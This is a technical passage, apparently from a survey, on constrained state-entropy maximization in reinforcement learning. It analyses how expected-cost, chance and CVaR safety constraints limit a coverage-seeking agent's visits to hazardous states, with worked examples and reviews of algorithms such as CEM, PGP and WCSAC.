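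The objective itself contains a deeper idealization. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies objectives that, like entropy, depend on the whole occupancy measure. It points out that this measure is an average over infinitely many runs, whereas a real agent runs a limited number of times, perhaps only once. The paper bounds the error caused by using the infinite-run average for such an agent, and questions whether policies that choose actions from the current state alone are sufficient when only one run counts.

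The unlimited slope disappears if the objective is instead the expected entropy of the states within a single run, because the value of a mixture of policies is then the average of their separate values. Take runs of 100 steps in the 90/10 environment. An agent that avoids the hazards can visit 80 safe states once and 10 safe states twice, for an entropy of 4.467 nats. Replacing one of the repeat visits with a hazardous step adds 0.0139 nats. That is 1.39 nats per unit of time share, and the rate is the same however small the budget. The agent still gains by using the whole budget, but a hazardous step now helps only if it improves the coverage of the run in which it happens.

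### Failure that ends later coverage

The derivation still holds when a crash ends the run or traps the agent, provided occupancy is averaged over runs. The agent loses the coverage it would have gained after the crash, but this loss is proportional to ε, and for small ε the gain from reaching a new state is larger.

How often the agent fails depends on when in a run it can fail. Suppose there are 100 safe states, one failure state that traps the agent, and no limit on cost. The agent gains entropy from time in the failure state until that time reaches 1/101 of the total. If every failure happens halfway through a run, and so takes up the second half, the agent reaches that share by failing on about 2% of runs. But if it can choose when to fail, it can visit each safe state once in a run of 101 steps and fail at the last step. Doing this on every run gives the highest possible entropy, both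 within each run and across runs, with a failure rate of 100%.

The nearest formal result concerns policy entropy instead of state entropy. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) study agents that maximize reward plus policy entropy, weighted by a temperature α, minus a penalty for failure. They call a state viable if the agent can avoid failure from there forever. A large enough finite penalty makes the optimal policy exactly safe, but only without the entropy term. With that term, the optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's long-run value after penalties. Like exp(−λc), this is never zero, so no finite penalty fully rules out unsafe actions.

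A large enough penalty can nonetheless make failure as unlikely as desired. For any δ > 0, there is provably a penalty above which the agent takes each action that leads out of the viable states with probability at most δ. This limit applies to each decision separately, so the risk can accumulate. If the agent faces one such action at each of 1,000 steps, and δ is 0.001, its probability of taking at least one of them can be as high as 63%. If the penalty applies only at the failure itself, the smallest sufficient penalty grows exponentially with the longest delay between leaving the viable states and failing.

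Once the penalty exceeds some finite value, the policy's mode, which always picks the most probable action, is completely safe. This is useful for an agent with a task to perform. But a coverage-seeking agent may rely on random actions to spread its visits, so switching to the mode could undo much of its coverage.

The theorem covers failures after which the agent can continue. Massiani and colleagues consider this the harder case, because an agent that collects no entropy after a failure has one more reason to avoid failing.

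Experiments have also found that policy entropy can make an agent more cautious. In a grid world with a fenced cliff, an agent at the edge has three moves instead of four, so its policy entropy is at most ln 3 instead of ln 4. At higher temperatures, the most probable path ran farther from the edge. In a pendulum task that rewarded leaning toward an angle the agent could not sustain, higher temperatures kept the pendulum more upright and helped it withstand stronger disturbances. But when a fixed penalty replaced the fence at the cliff, the entropy bonus outweighed the penalty at high enough temperatures and made the policy less safe.

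An agent that maximizes policy entropy has a reason to avoid states with few safe actions, such as a cliff edge. This caution probably doesn't carry over to an agent that maximizes state entropy, because the cliff edge is another state for it to cover.

### Constrained Entropy Maximization

Yang and Spaan proposed an early practical algorithm for the constrained problem in 2023, Constrained Entropy Maximization (CEM). It adopts the entropy estimate of MEPOL, the unconstrained algorithm of Mutti and colleagues, and adds an adjustable weight ω on cost. After each batch of runs, CEM sets

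ω ← max(0, ω + η(C̄ − d)),

where C̄ is the average run cost in the batch and η is a learning rate. The weight rises after a batch over budget and falls after one under budget. CEM then adjusts the policy to raise the estimated entropy and lower the cost, multiplied by ω, within a limit on how far the state distribution may shift in one round. It uses discounted costs for these adjustments because they are less noisy, and actual costs for updating ω.

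The solution that CEM approximates satisfies ω(E[C] − d) = 0, so either the weight ω is zero and the budget d makes no difference, or the agent uses the whole budget on average. Once the weight has settled, the update gives the agent no reason to keep its average cost below d.

Yang and Spaan tested CEM in five simulated environments, with ten random seeds in each. BasicNav is a flat map with a hazard in the middle. In MountainCar, a car must not go too far left, and in CartPole, a cart must stay within a certain region. In PointGoal and CarButton, a robot moves among several hazards. Every unsafe step has a cost of 1. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) lists the budgets and run lengths, which together determine the share of steps that may be unsafe.

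| Environment | Budget | Steps per run | Unsafe steps allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BasicNav | 10 | 1,200 | 0.83% |
| MountainCar | 0.5 | 400 | 0.13% |
| CartPole | 5 | 300 | 1.67% |
| PointGoal | 25 | 500 | 5% |
| CarButton | 25 | 500 | 5% |

Unconstrained MEPOL explored widely in every environment but exceeded the budget. Heat maps of its visits in the three simpler environments show that it covered unsafe areas as well as safe ones, as expected from an objective that doesn't distinguish between them. Yang and Spaan also tried two versions of a constrained method that maximizes policy entropy, one with a bonus for states far from their neighbors. Both learned safe policies but explored poorly in BasicNav, PointGoal and CarButton. Only CEM ended with both wide coverage and an average cost within the budget.

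They then used the learned policies to guide agents on new tasks in PointGoal and CarButton. Agents guided by MEPOL reached high rewards quickly but were not clearly safer than agents learning from scratch. A very cautious guide kept the agent safe but made it perform worse than one with no guide. CEM's policy helped with both reward and safety, which is a practical argument against setting the budget to zero.

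The safety results are all averages, and the bands around the curves show variation between seeds, not between runs of one policy. In BasicNav, an agent that spent one run in 120 entirely inside the hazard, and otherwise avoided it, would have an average cost of 10. It would look as safe as an agent that spent ten steps just inside its edge in every run. CEM would also have trouble detecting the difference. Yang reports using 20 episodes in all experiments, and a batch of that size would include a run inside the hazard only about 15% of the time. After any batch without one, the measured cost would be zero and the weight on cost would fall.

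In the thesis, Yang warns that limiting expected cost can be hazardous if one ignores the tail of the distribution, and develops a CVaR method for agents with ordinary rewards. In the chapter on CEM, however, Yang still limits expected cost.

### Policy Gradient Penalty

Wolf and colleagues published Policy Gradient Penalty (PGP) in April 2026. It replaces CEM's adjustable weight with a fixed penalty and minimizes

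−H + β · max(0, R)²,

where H is state-action entropy, R is the amount by which expected discounted cost exceeds the limit, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In each round, PGP estimates the occupancy measure from a batch of runs. It turns the slopes of the entropy and the penalty into temporary rewards for each state-action pair, then takes an ordinary policy-gradient step.

A squared penalty has zero slope at the limit, so the minimum lies slightly beyond it whenever extra budget has value. In the 90/10 example, the agent spends 1.9% of its time in hazards instead of 1% when β = 100, and raising β to 10,000 reduces this to 1.01%. For the same reason, the theoretical guarantee requires β to grow in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The last policy's entropy shortfall and excess cost are then each at most ε, on average over the randomness of training. The number of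 runs needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, which is a factor of 10¹² for ε = 0.01. Wolf and colleagues think this is conservative, and their grid-world experiments worked with batches of eight runs.

That grid world has four holes in the middle. A step in a hole costs 50, any other step costs −0.001, and the limit is zero. The negative costs of safe steps offset the cost of steps in holes, so the agent may take about one (discounted) step in 50,000 in a hole. The zero limit is therefore not a zero budget in the sense of the derivation.

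Wolf and colleagues examined the policies from the last 1,000 rounds of training for ten seeds, 10,000 policies in all. The constraint value was at most 0.01 for 92% of PGP's policies, compared with 51% for an earlier method, which adjusts its weight during training and kept oscillating. A value of 0.01 means being in a hole on about one step in 4,500, so a policy can pass this test while being in a hole eleven times as often as nominally allowed.

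In the other safety experiment, a cart had to swing up a pole without leaving a central stretch of track. PGP met the same tolerance in 94% of late policies, compared with 53% for the earlier method. As entropy rose during training, the constraint value climbed toward its threshold, and the later policies drove the cart close to the edge of its permitted stretch. This fits the derivation, although using the extra room also let the agent swing the pole up faster.

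These percentages count policies whose average cost is acceptable. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Yang and Spaan reports how C varies across the runs of a single policy, so their results don't show whether an agent uses a little of its budget in every run or most of it in a few disastrous ones.

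## Chance constraints limit how often harm happens, not how bad it is

A safety budget can also be a chance constraint, which sets a maximum probability δ for runs that the designer counts as failures. A policy therefore can't make up for frequent failures with many low-harm runs. But the constraint counts all failures equally, so it doesn't limit the harm in the fraction δ of runs that may fail. A coverage-seeking agent can use those runs to reach states it would otherwise never see.

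### Joint, per-step and threshold constraints

The joint chance constraint applies to the run as a whole:

P(s_t is safe for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2022) calls a policy (1 − δ)-safe if it satisfies the chance constraint, under which a single unsafe step makes the run a failure.

The per-step constraint is weaker because it requires only that P(s_t is unsafe) ≤ δ separately for each t. With δ = 1% and runs of 100 steps, the share of runs that contain an unsafe step can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if the same 1% of runs are unsafe at every step, and 63% if each step is independently unsafe with probability 1%. It is 100% if every run has exactly one unsafe step, at a uniformly random time.

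The threshold constraint, P(C > b) ≤ δ, suits harms that are tolerable in small amounts, such as wear on a motor.

As noted earlier, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of entering an unsafe state. The reason is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ Σ_t P(s_t is unsafe) = E[number of unsafe steps].

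Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to δ is therefore sufficient to satisfy the joint constraint, but not necessary. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) shows that this limit implies the joint constraint, which in turn implies a looser limit of δT, because a failed run has at most T unsafe steps. For δ = 5% and T = 1,000, the two limits are 0.05 and 50. A policy that enters the unsafe region on 4% of runs and stays for 200 steps each time satisfies the joint constraint, but it averages 8 unsafe steps per run, which is 160 times the sufficient limit.

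### What a coverage-seeking agent does with a failed run

Costs are never negative, so once C passes b, it stays above b and the run counts as a failure whatever the agent does next. Under the joint constraint, this happens at the first unsafe step. From then on, the constraint gives the agent no reason to leave the unsafe region or limit the damage there.

A coverage-seeking agent has a use for this freedom, though an agent with an ordinary reward may not. The states it has visited least add the most entropy per step, and under a tight constraint those are the unsafe ones. The earlier example has 90 safe and 10 hazardous states. If runs last 100 steps and the agent can start in any state and move freely between states, its best policy under a joint constraint with δ = 1% is to keep 99% of its runs entirely safe and spend the other 1% entirely in hazards. Its state entropy is then 4.534 nats,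 the same as under an expected-cost budget that allows 1% of its time in hazards.

At δ = 10%, the constraint does not reduce the agent's entropy. The agent spends one run in ten entirely among the hazards, and its coverage across runs is perfectly even. An agent that picked a state uniformly at random at every step would have the same occupancy measure, but it would enter a hazard on 99.997% of runs. The joint constraint therefore makes harmful runs much rarer by concentrating the harm in a few runs.

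The joint constraint also counts all unsafe states equally, however bad each one is. In the earlier example with graded costs, the agent spent about one step in 800 billion in the catastrophic state. Under a joint constraint with δ = 1%, it spends one step in a thousand there, because it divides the 1% evenly among the ten unsafe states.

The threshold constraint counts costs only up to the threshold. In the locomotion tasks with a speed limit, if b = 25 and δ = 1%, the robot may speed for 25 steps on 99% of runs and for all 1,000 steps on the other 1%. Its mean cost is then 0.99 × 25 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 34.75, which an expected-cost budget of 25 would forbid.

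The argument that the best policy visits every reachable state also applies to chance constraints, because a mixture's failure probability is the weighted average of its policies' failure probabilities. The agent can again use a policy that reaches a new state in a small fraction of its runs, and offset those with runs of a policy that never fails. This works for any allowed failure probability δ above zero, however harmful the new state is.

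The agent must be able to randomize, and it must either remember what it drew or base its actions on the history of the run. In the second case, it reproduces the mixture by taking each action with the probability the mixture would give it after the same history. The argument fails for deterministic policies. In an environment without randomness, a deterministic policy produces the same run every time, so its failure probability is either 0 or 1, and any δ below 1 forbids failure.

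Counting failures loses little information when they are all equally bad, so a chance constraint is a natural choice for a robot that either falls off a cliff or doesn't. It is a worse choice when damage grows with the time spent in a region, or when a few states are far worse than the others.

*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2024) combines a limit on the probability of failure with an entropy objective over a simulator's physical parameters, such as masses and friction. The method trains robot policies while varying these parameters between runs, and it widens their distribution as long as the policy still succeeds with a high enough probability. This produces a wide variety of simulated dynamics but does not require the robot to visit a wide variety of states.

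### Many runs

A limit of δ applies to one run. If an agent makes N independent runs, each with failure probability δ, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − δ)^N.

| δ per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A coverage-seeking agent at its optimum fails with probability exactly δ whenever the constraint reduces its entropy, so the table gives its actual risk. For many other agents, δ is only an upper limit, and the actual failure rate may be far lower. With δ = 1%, the coverage-seeking agent's first failure comes after 100 runs on average. This matters most when the harm is irreversible, because it may prevent any further runs.

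To keep the probability of any failure over 1,000 runs at 1%, a designer needs a δ of about one in 100,000. Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, by Bagci and colleagues' calculation. If failures share a common cause, the runs are not independent and the formula no longer holds, but the probability of at least one failure in N runs is still at most Nδ by the union bound.

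### Why the constraint is hard to optimize

Suppose an agent passes two doors in each run and may open either, both or neither. Opening a door costs 1 and doesn't affect where the agent goes next. A run fails if its total cost exceeds b = 1, so it fails only if the agent opens both doors. A policy that always opens just the first door never fails, and neither does one that always opens just the second. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that opens each door independently with probability 1/2, which fails on 25% of runs. A chance constraint with δ = 1% therefore permits both original policies but not their average, so the set of permitted policies is not convex.

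No formula in the ordinary occupancies can express the chance constraint either, so the linear program for expected cost no longer applies. An agent could instead toss one coin at the start of the run and open only the door the coin picks. It opens each door on half of its runs, as the other agent does, so the two have the same occupancy measure, state entropy and expected cost, but this agent never fails.

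Adding information to the state can restore the lost structure. For the joint constraint, one extra bit recording whether the run has already failed is enough. For the threshold constraint, the state must include the remaining budget, b minus the cost so far. The failure probability is then the probability of ending the run with a negative budget, which is linear in the occupancies of the enlarged states, and state entropy is still concave in them. So for a small, fully known environment, chance-constrained coverage is a convex problem if the agent may randomize. The problem is large, though, because every combination of state, remaining budget and time step needs its own variables.

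### Tracking the remaining budget

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) uses the remaining budget to bound failure probabilities when transition probabilities are unknown. The core of its method is a recursion that works backward from the end of the run.

A small case shows how it works. A robot crosses an icy yard in three steps and slips at each step with probability 0.1. Each slip costs 1, and the threshold is 1, so the run fails at the second slip. Let q(m, k) be the probability of failure with remaining budget m and k steps to go. Then

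q(m, k) = 0.1 · q(m − 1, k − 1) + 0.9 · q(m, k − 1).

| Steps to go | Budget of 1 left | Budget of 0 left | Budget exceeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.271 | 1 |

The robot starts with a budget of 1 and three steps to go, so it fails with probability 2.8%. If it could choose its actions, its policy could depend on the budget, for example by walking more slowly after the first slip. The last column is 1 whatever the robot does, so after a violation the constraint gives it no incentive to avoid further slips.

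For a general environment, where the policy takes action a in state s with remaining budget m at time t, the recursion is

q(s, m, t) = Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) · q(s', m − w_t(s, a), t + 1),

where w_t(s, a) is the charge for that step. Lu and Yi study endless runs with discounted costs, so they first have to make the table finite. They choose a small allowance and cut the run off at a step after which the remaining discounted cost can't exceed it. They subtract the allowance from the threshold, divide what is left into small units, and round every charge up to a whole unit. All of this overstates the cost, so a policy that passes the rounded test also satisfies the original constraint.

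Because the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm draws n sample outcomes for each state-action pair and forms a set of plausible distributions around the observed frequencies. At each point in the recursion, it uses the plausible distribution that gives the highest failure probability. With high probability, every set contains the true distribution for its state-action pair, and the resulting bounds then hold for every deterministic policy in the class, including one the algorithm picks after seeing the data. Testing policies one by one would be impractical because their number can grow exponentially with the number of states.

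Finally, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose bound lies a little below δ. If no policy qualifies, it returns "unresolved."

The number of samples it needs is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

|S||A| · [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor and ε is the permitted loss of reward. The margin ρ comes in because the guarantee compares the chosen policy with the best one whose failure probability, in the rounded test, is at most δ − ρ. The first term is the same as for an ordinary MDP. The second is the price of certifying safety, and it grows quickly for rare failures because ρ can't be larger than δ. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.001, it is 100 million samples per state-action pair.

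Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm can do much better on the hardest problems. But the problems they construct for the safety term have a δ of roughly 22% or more, so the bound doesn't rule out more efficient ways to certify very small failure probabilities.

The guarantee assumes that each action has a limited number of possible outcomes and that the costs are known. The learner must be able to sample any action in any state, including the dangerous ones, which in practice requires a simulator. It also needs a planner that can solve the final selection problem, which is NP-hard even in a known environment without randomness because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit. The algorithm maximizes reward over deterministic policies. Its safety bounds don't depend on the objective, so they could also certify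 a deterministic policy trained for coverage, but they don't directly apply to the randomized policies that coverage usually needs.

Lu and Yi tested the algorithm on a synthetic problem with eight successive choices between a safe and a risky action. Risky actions earn more but have a 1.4% to 4% chance of leading to a bad state, compared with 0.2% for safe ones. The limit on the failure probability was 13%. The algorithm found no certifiable policy with 1,000 samples per state-action pair. It succeeded in 30 of 150 trials with 2,000 samples, and in every trial with 5,000 or more. Every policy it returned satisfied the true constraint.

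The comparison method limited expected cost to δb, which guarantees the same limit on failure probability by Markov's inequality. With eight million samples per pair, the chance-constrained policies achieved an average reward of 4.400, close to the optimum of 4.404. The comparison method achieved 3.908, so constraining failure probability directly gave about 13% more reward here.

The set-up also shows how discounting can weaken a chance constraint. A visit to the bad state has a cost of 1, the discount factor is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5. Since 0.95^13 is 0.513 and 0.95^14 is 0.488, a visit counts as a failure only if it happens by step 13. An agent could enter the bad state at step 14 of every run and still have a failure probability of zero.

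In a second experiment, the agent controlled a battery in a simulated power grid with 14 connection points, and the constraint limited the probability of too much overload on the lines. With 5,000 samples per pair, the algorithm found the best policy in all 60 trials. The expected-cost method returned nothing with 10,000 samples or fewer, but with a million samples its reward was only 0.2% lower. The benefit of constraining the probability directly therefore depends heavily on the problem.

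### Learning from whole runs

The table of failure probabilities becomes unmanageable in large environments. In the synthetic problem, the algorithm divided the threshold into 1,279 units and cut runs off at step 217, which turns ten states into about 2.8 million combinations. For larger problems, researchers usually train a neural network by policy gradient, which repeatedly shifts the policy's parameters in the direction that improves an estimate. For the joint constraint, this requires the gradient of the probability of staying safe. Chen and colleagues derived what they believe was the first explicit formula in 2022:

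∇P(safe run) = E[G · Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)],

where G is 1 if every state in the run is safe and 0 otherwise. After a fully safe run, the update makes every action in it more likely. After a run with even one unsafe step, G is zero and the safety term changes nothing, so the agent learns about safety only from its successes.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues replaced G with a quantity that varies from step to step: the estimated probability of staying safe for the rest of the run if every state so far has been safe, and zero otherwise. This lets an agent learn from the safe part of a run that later fails. Their proof that the change reduces variance covers only a simplified expression without the gradient terms, but their training curves in a navigation task also became steadier.

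In both versions, the safety term is zero for every action the agent takes in an unsafe state. If one added a coverage objective, only that objective would influence the agent's behavior there, apart from whatever a neural network generalizes from similar safe states.

Chen and colleagues argue that constraining the probability of harm directly gives a better trade-off between reward and safety than constraining cumulative cost. Part of this follows from the definitions. If an expected-cost limit is strict enough to guarantee the joint chance constraint, every policy that meets the limit also meets the constraint. The best reward under the joint constraint is therefore at least as high, though training may not find a policy that achieves it.

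They tested this with a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below a limit for the whole descent, with a target of 95% safe runs. They trained ten policies with each method and evaluated each policy on 200 landings.

| Training method | Safe landings |
| --- | --- |
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Cumulative constraint | 89.0% |
| Chance constraint, 2022 gradient | 93.3% |
| Chance constraint, 2023 gradient | 95.3% |

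The newer method also earned nearly as much reward as the unconstrained one. However, a policy that met the sufficient cumulative limit would have landed safely at least 95% of the time. The baseline either failed to meet its limit or had a looser one, so the choice of constraint alone doesn't explain the gap.

They also report results for two navigation tasks in Safety Gym, a standard benchmark. In the task with a simulated car, the chance-constrained method had a safety score of 99.1%, compared with 89.4% for a cumulative method. But the cumulative method's standard deviation was 29.8 points. With that mean, scores between 0 and 100 can vary this much only if about a tenth are near zero and nearly all the others are near 100. The chance-constrained method may have avoided an occasional total failure of training, which is useful, but the result is weak evidence that it makes a typical policy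 safer.

Lu and Yi give a similar gradient method for the threshold constraint, with a policy that can depend on the remaining budget. They tried a simpler version on their synthetic problem, with a policy that doesn't depend on the remaining budget. Training took 168 million runs, and they then tested one of the resulting policies on 602,267 new runs. The estimated failure rate was 12.6%, which stayed below the 13% limit after they added a margin for error. Separate testing is valuable because the safety guarantee then doesn't depend on whether training worked well.

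In the same problem, the best deterministic policy earns 4.404. A randomized policy found by numerical search earns 4.510 and fails with probability 13%, exactly the limit.

### A humanoid and a drone

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends a constrained training method to chance constraints and uses it to train policies for real robots. The method computes an ordinary policy update. If that update would violate a safety condition based on the estimated constraint value, the method replaces it with the closest update that meets the condition.

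The theory covers chance constraints, but Mestres and colleagues trained the robots with a limit on discounted expected cost, relying on the union bound. They found that using the joint constraint directly "tends to stall learning," possibly because a signal that is either 0 or 1 for a whole run gives the agent too little information. They smoothed the cost so that the agent also had a reason to stay away from the edge of the safe region.

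Discounting weakens the guarantee that this substitute provides. Mestres and colleagues prove that the failure probability is at most δκ, where κ is the average of γ^(−t) over the steps of the run and equals 1 without discounting. The humanoid's runs had 500 steps, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. For these values κ is about 30, so the bound is about 3, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety the robots achieved.

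The measured results were better than the theory. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl under limits on its posture, and it broke those limits much less often than when trained the same way without a constraint. In the squatting task, the method was also safer than two established methods that limit expected cost. A fixed penalty for unsafe behavior worked about as well, but only with a well-chosen weight. The policies ran on the physical robot without further training, and a small Crazyflie drone avoided obstacles moving toward it while staying inside its arena.

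These experiments support expected-cost training as a practical way to make failures rarer. They provide much less evidence about a specific failure probability on hardware, since the violation rates come from simulation. The robots also had set tasks and, unlike a coverage-seeking agent, gained nothing simply by entering unsafe states.

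## CVaR constraints limit the average of the worst runs

A CVaR constraint limits the average cost of the worst runs, so unlike a chance constraint, it depends on how bad those runs are. A run that costs 1,000 adds ten times as much to the average as one that costs 100. The constraint makes severe runs rarer but does not rule them out.

The value at risk, VaR_α(C), is the smallest value c such that at least a fraction 1 − α of runs have cost at most c. Requiring VaR_α(C) ≤ b is therefore the same as the chance constraint P(C > b) ≤ α. CVaR_α(C) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs.

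In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, 90 runs have a cost of 0 and 10 runs have a cost of 100 each. The mean is 10, well within a budget of 25.

| Worst fraction α | VaR | CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 0 | 50 |
| 40% | 0 | 25 |

The policy costs nothing in 90% of runs and 100 in each of the other 10%. At α = 10%, its value at risk is therefore zero, but its CVaR is 100. It meets a CVaR budget of 25 only if α is at least 40%, because the worst 40% of runs cost 25 on average.

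Some papers, such as Yang's, simplify CVaR to the mean cost of the runs that cost at least the value at risk. This works for continuous costs, but in this example the value at risk is zero and no run costs less, so the formula averages every run and gives 10 instead of 100.

### What the constraint permits

Suppose CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, and let p be the probability that a run costs at least x, for some x above d. If p were α or more, the worst fraction α would consist entirely of such runs and would average more than d. So p is less than α, and all the runs that cost x or more belong to the worst fraction. They contribute at least px/α to its average, and the other runs in it cannot contribute less than zero. Therefore px/α ≤ d, or

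P(C ≥ x) ≤ αd/x.

This bound is α times the Markov bound for an expected-cost budget of d. A policy reaches it if its cost is x with probability αd/x and zero otherwise. With d = 25 and α = 10%, a robot may break its speed limit for all 1,000 steps on one run in 400, compared with one in 40 under the expected-cost constraint. Over 100 runs, the probability of at least one such run falls from about 92% to 22%.

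CVaR is never less than the mean, so CVaR_α(C) ≤ d implies E[C] ≤ d. CVaR is also at most the mean divided by α, a bound that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses, so E[C] ≤ αd implies CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. If all the cost falls within the worst fraction α of runs, a CVaR budget of d is equivalent to an expected-cost budget of αd.

Keswani and colleagues also derive a tighter limit on the probability of exceeding d by assuming that costs beyond the value at risk follow an exponential distribution. The probability is then at most α/e, or about 37% of α. (Their printed formula has 1 − α in place of α because the proof switches to using α for the share of runs outside the tail.) The assumption is doubtful for an agent that can shape its own costs. It could incur a cost slightly above d on almost a fraction α of runs and no cost on the rest. It would then meet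 the constraint but exceed d almost three times as often as the formula allows.

### When a coverage-seeking agent still visits every state

Under an expected-cost budget, the best coverage policy includes every reachable state. Whether this also holds for CVaR depends on how the constraint responds to mixing policies. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use a formula that helps here:

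CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + (1/α) E[max(0, C − ν)] }.

For each threshold ν, the expression divides the mean excess above ν by α and then adds ν. It is smallest when ν equals the value at risk.

Suppose a policy has a CVaR below d and never visits some reachable state z. Now let the agent follow a different policy in a fraction ε of its runs, one that reaches z at a mean cost of K. If ν is unchanged, the expression rises by at most εK/α, and the true CVaR cannot exceed this new value. For small enough ε, the mixture still satisfies the constraint, and the first visits to z raise the entropy as before. A policy whose CVaR is below d therefore cannot be optimal if it never visits some reachable state.

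If the policy already uses the whole budget, offsetting costly runs with zero-cost ones, as in the earlier argument, can fail for CVaR. CVaR is a minimum over ν of expressions that are linear in the distribution of runs, so it is concave in that distribution. The CVaR of a mixture is therefore at least the weighted average of the policies' CVaRs, and often higher. For example, if 90% of runs cost nothing and 10% cost 100, the CVaR at 10% is 100, the same as if every run cost 100.

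Suppose an agent enters one of three rooms at the start of each run and stays there. A run has a cost of 0 in room A, 1 in room B, and 10 in room Z, the catastrophic room. The table shows the policies with the highest state entropy.

| Constraint | A | B | Z | State entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E[C] ≤ 1 | 52.3% | 41.9% | 5.8% | 1.25 bits |
| CVaR at 10% ≤ 1.5 | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.56% | 1.04 bits |
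| CVaR at 10% ≤ 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 bit |

If the agent divides its runs evenly between A and B, the worst tenth are all in B and cost 1 each, so the CVaR is 1. With a CVaR budget of 1.5, the agent visits Z on one run in 180. With a budget of 1, it can't move any runs to Z from this even split, because moving a fraction ε of them raises the CVaR to 1 + 90ε. Extra runs in A don't offset this increase as long as at least a tenth of all runs are in B or Z. To visit Z at all, the agent would have to give up most of its runs in B, which would leave it with about 0.47 bits. The best policy with a budget of 1 therefore never enters the catastrophic room, although the budget is positive.

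This protection is fragile because it depends on the cost of B matching the budget exactly. If a run in B cost 0.99, the agent would visit Z on about one run in 9,000. If B did not exist, it would visit Z on 1% of runs (the αd/x bound), compared with 10% under the expected-cost constraint. More generally, if the agent can cut its ordinary costs very slightly without losing much coverage, it can visit Z on rare runs and still satisfy the CVaR constraint.

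Concavity also complicates the optimization because, as with chance constraints, the permitted policies don't form a convex set. A policy that splits evenly between A and B meets the budget of 1, and so does one that enters Z on 1% of runs and A on the rest, but an even mixture of the two policies has a CVaR of 1.45. In a small, known environment, adding the cost so far to the state helps here too. Maximizing state entropy is then a convex problem for each fixed ν, and the solution with the highest entropy across all values of ν is the optimal one.

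### From the formula to a training method

Chow and colleagues turned the formula into a learning algorithm for agents with an ordinary objective. It adjusts the policy, the threshold ν, and a weight on the constraint together. The threshold rises when more than a fraction α of runs exceed it and falls when fewer do, so it settles at the value at risk. The weight rises when the estimated CVaR exceeds its limit. The policy changes to improve its objective and reduce the excess above ν. Some versions of the algorithm include the accumulated cost in the state, because the effect of additional cost depends on how close the run is to ν. Chow and colleagues proved that the method converges to locally optimal policies, and tested it on an optimal-stopping problem and on personalized advertising.

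*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) instead constrains reward, requiring the average return of the worst runs to stay above a threshold. This constraint doesn't apply to an agent trained without a reward.

Yang's Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) estimates the tail with a critic, a neural network that predicts the costs that follow an action. The first version predicts the mean and variance of these costs and treats their distribution as Gaussian. For α = 10%, its CVaR estimate is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. In the 90/10 example, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so the estimate is about 63 instead of 100. The formula can also overestimate CVaR. If one run in 400 costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, it gives about 90 instead of 25.

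Yang compared this version with a method that limited expected cost, using a robot that had to reach a goal near a hazard. Each method had 300 test runs and a budget of 15.

| Training constraint | Mean cost | Average of worst 10% | Mean return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CVaR at 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| CVaR at 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The agent with an expected-cost limit had a mean cost of 14.3, so the worst tenth of its runs could average at most 143. Their average was very close to that, which means almost all the cost fell in a tenth of the runs. Constraining CVaR at 10% reduced both the mean and the average of the worst tenth about tenfold, but the remaining cost was just as concentrated. The extra safety also lowered the return.

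A second version of WCSAC replaces the Gaussian with a network that predicts any quantile of the cost, and averages predictions from the worst fraction α. In a harder task, where a simulated car pressed buttons among moving obstacles, the budget was 25 and α was 50%. The worst half of runs had an average cost of 63.0 with the Gaussian critic and 20.1 with the quantile critic, but the mean return fell from 7.06 to 0.64. Yang suggests that the Gaussian critic had wrongly classified its policy as safe. The weight on cost settled at a low value, and safety stopped improving.

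### Discounted predictions and whole runs

Even an accurate critic may measure the wrong quantity, because it predicts the discounted future cost from one state and action. Tetteh and Fleming point out that this is not interchangeable with the realized cost of a whole run.

One difference comes from discounting. Yang converts a whole-run budget d into a discounted one,

d(1 − γ^T)/((1 − γ)T),

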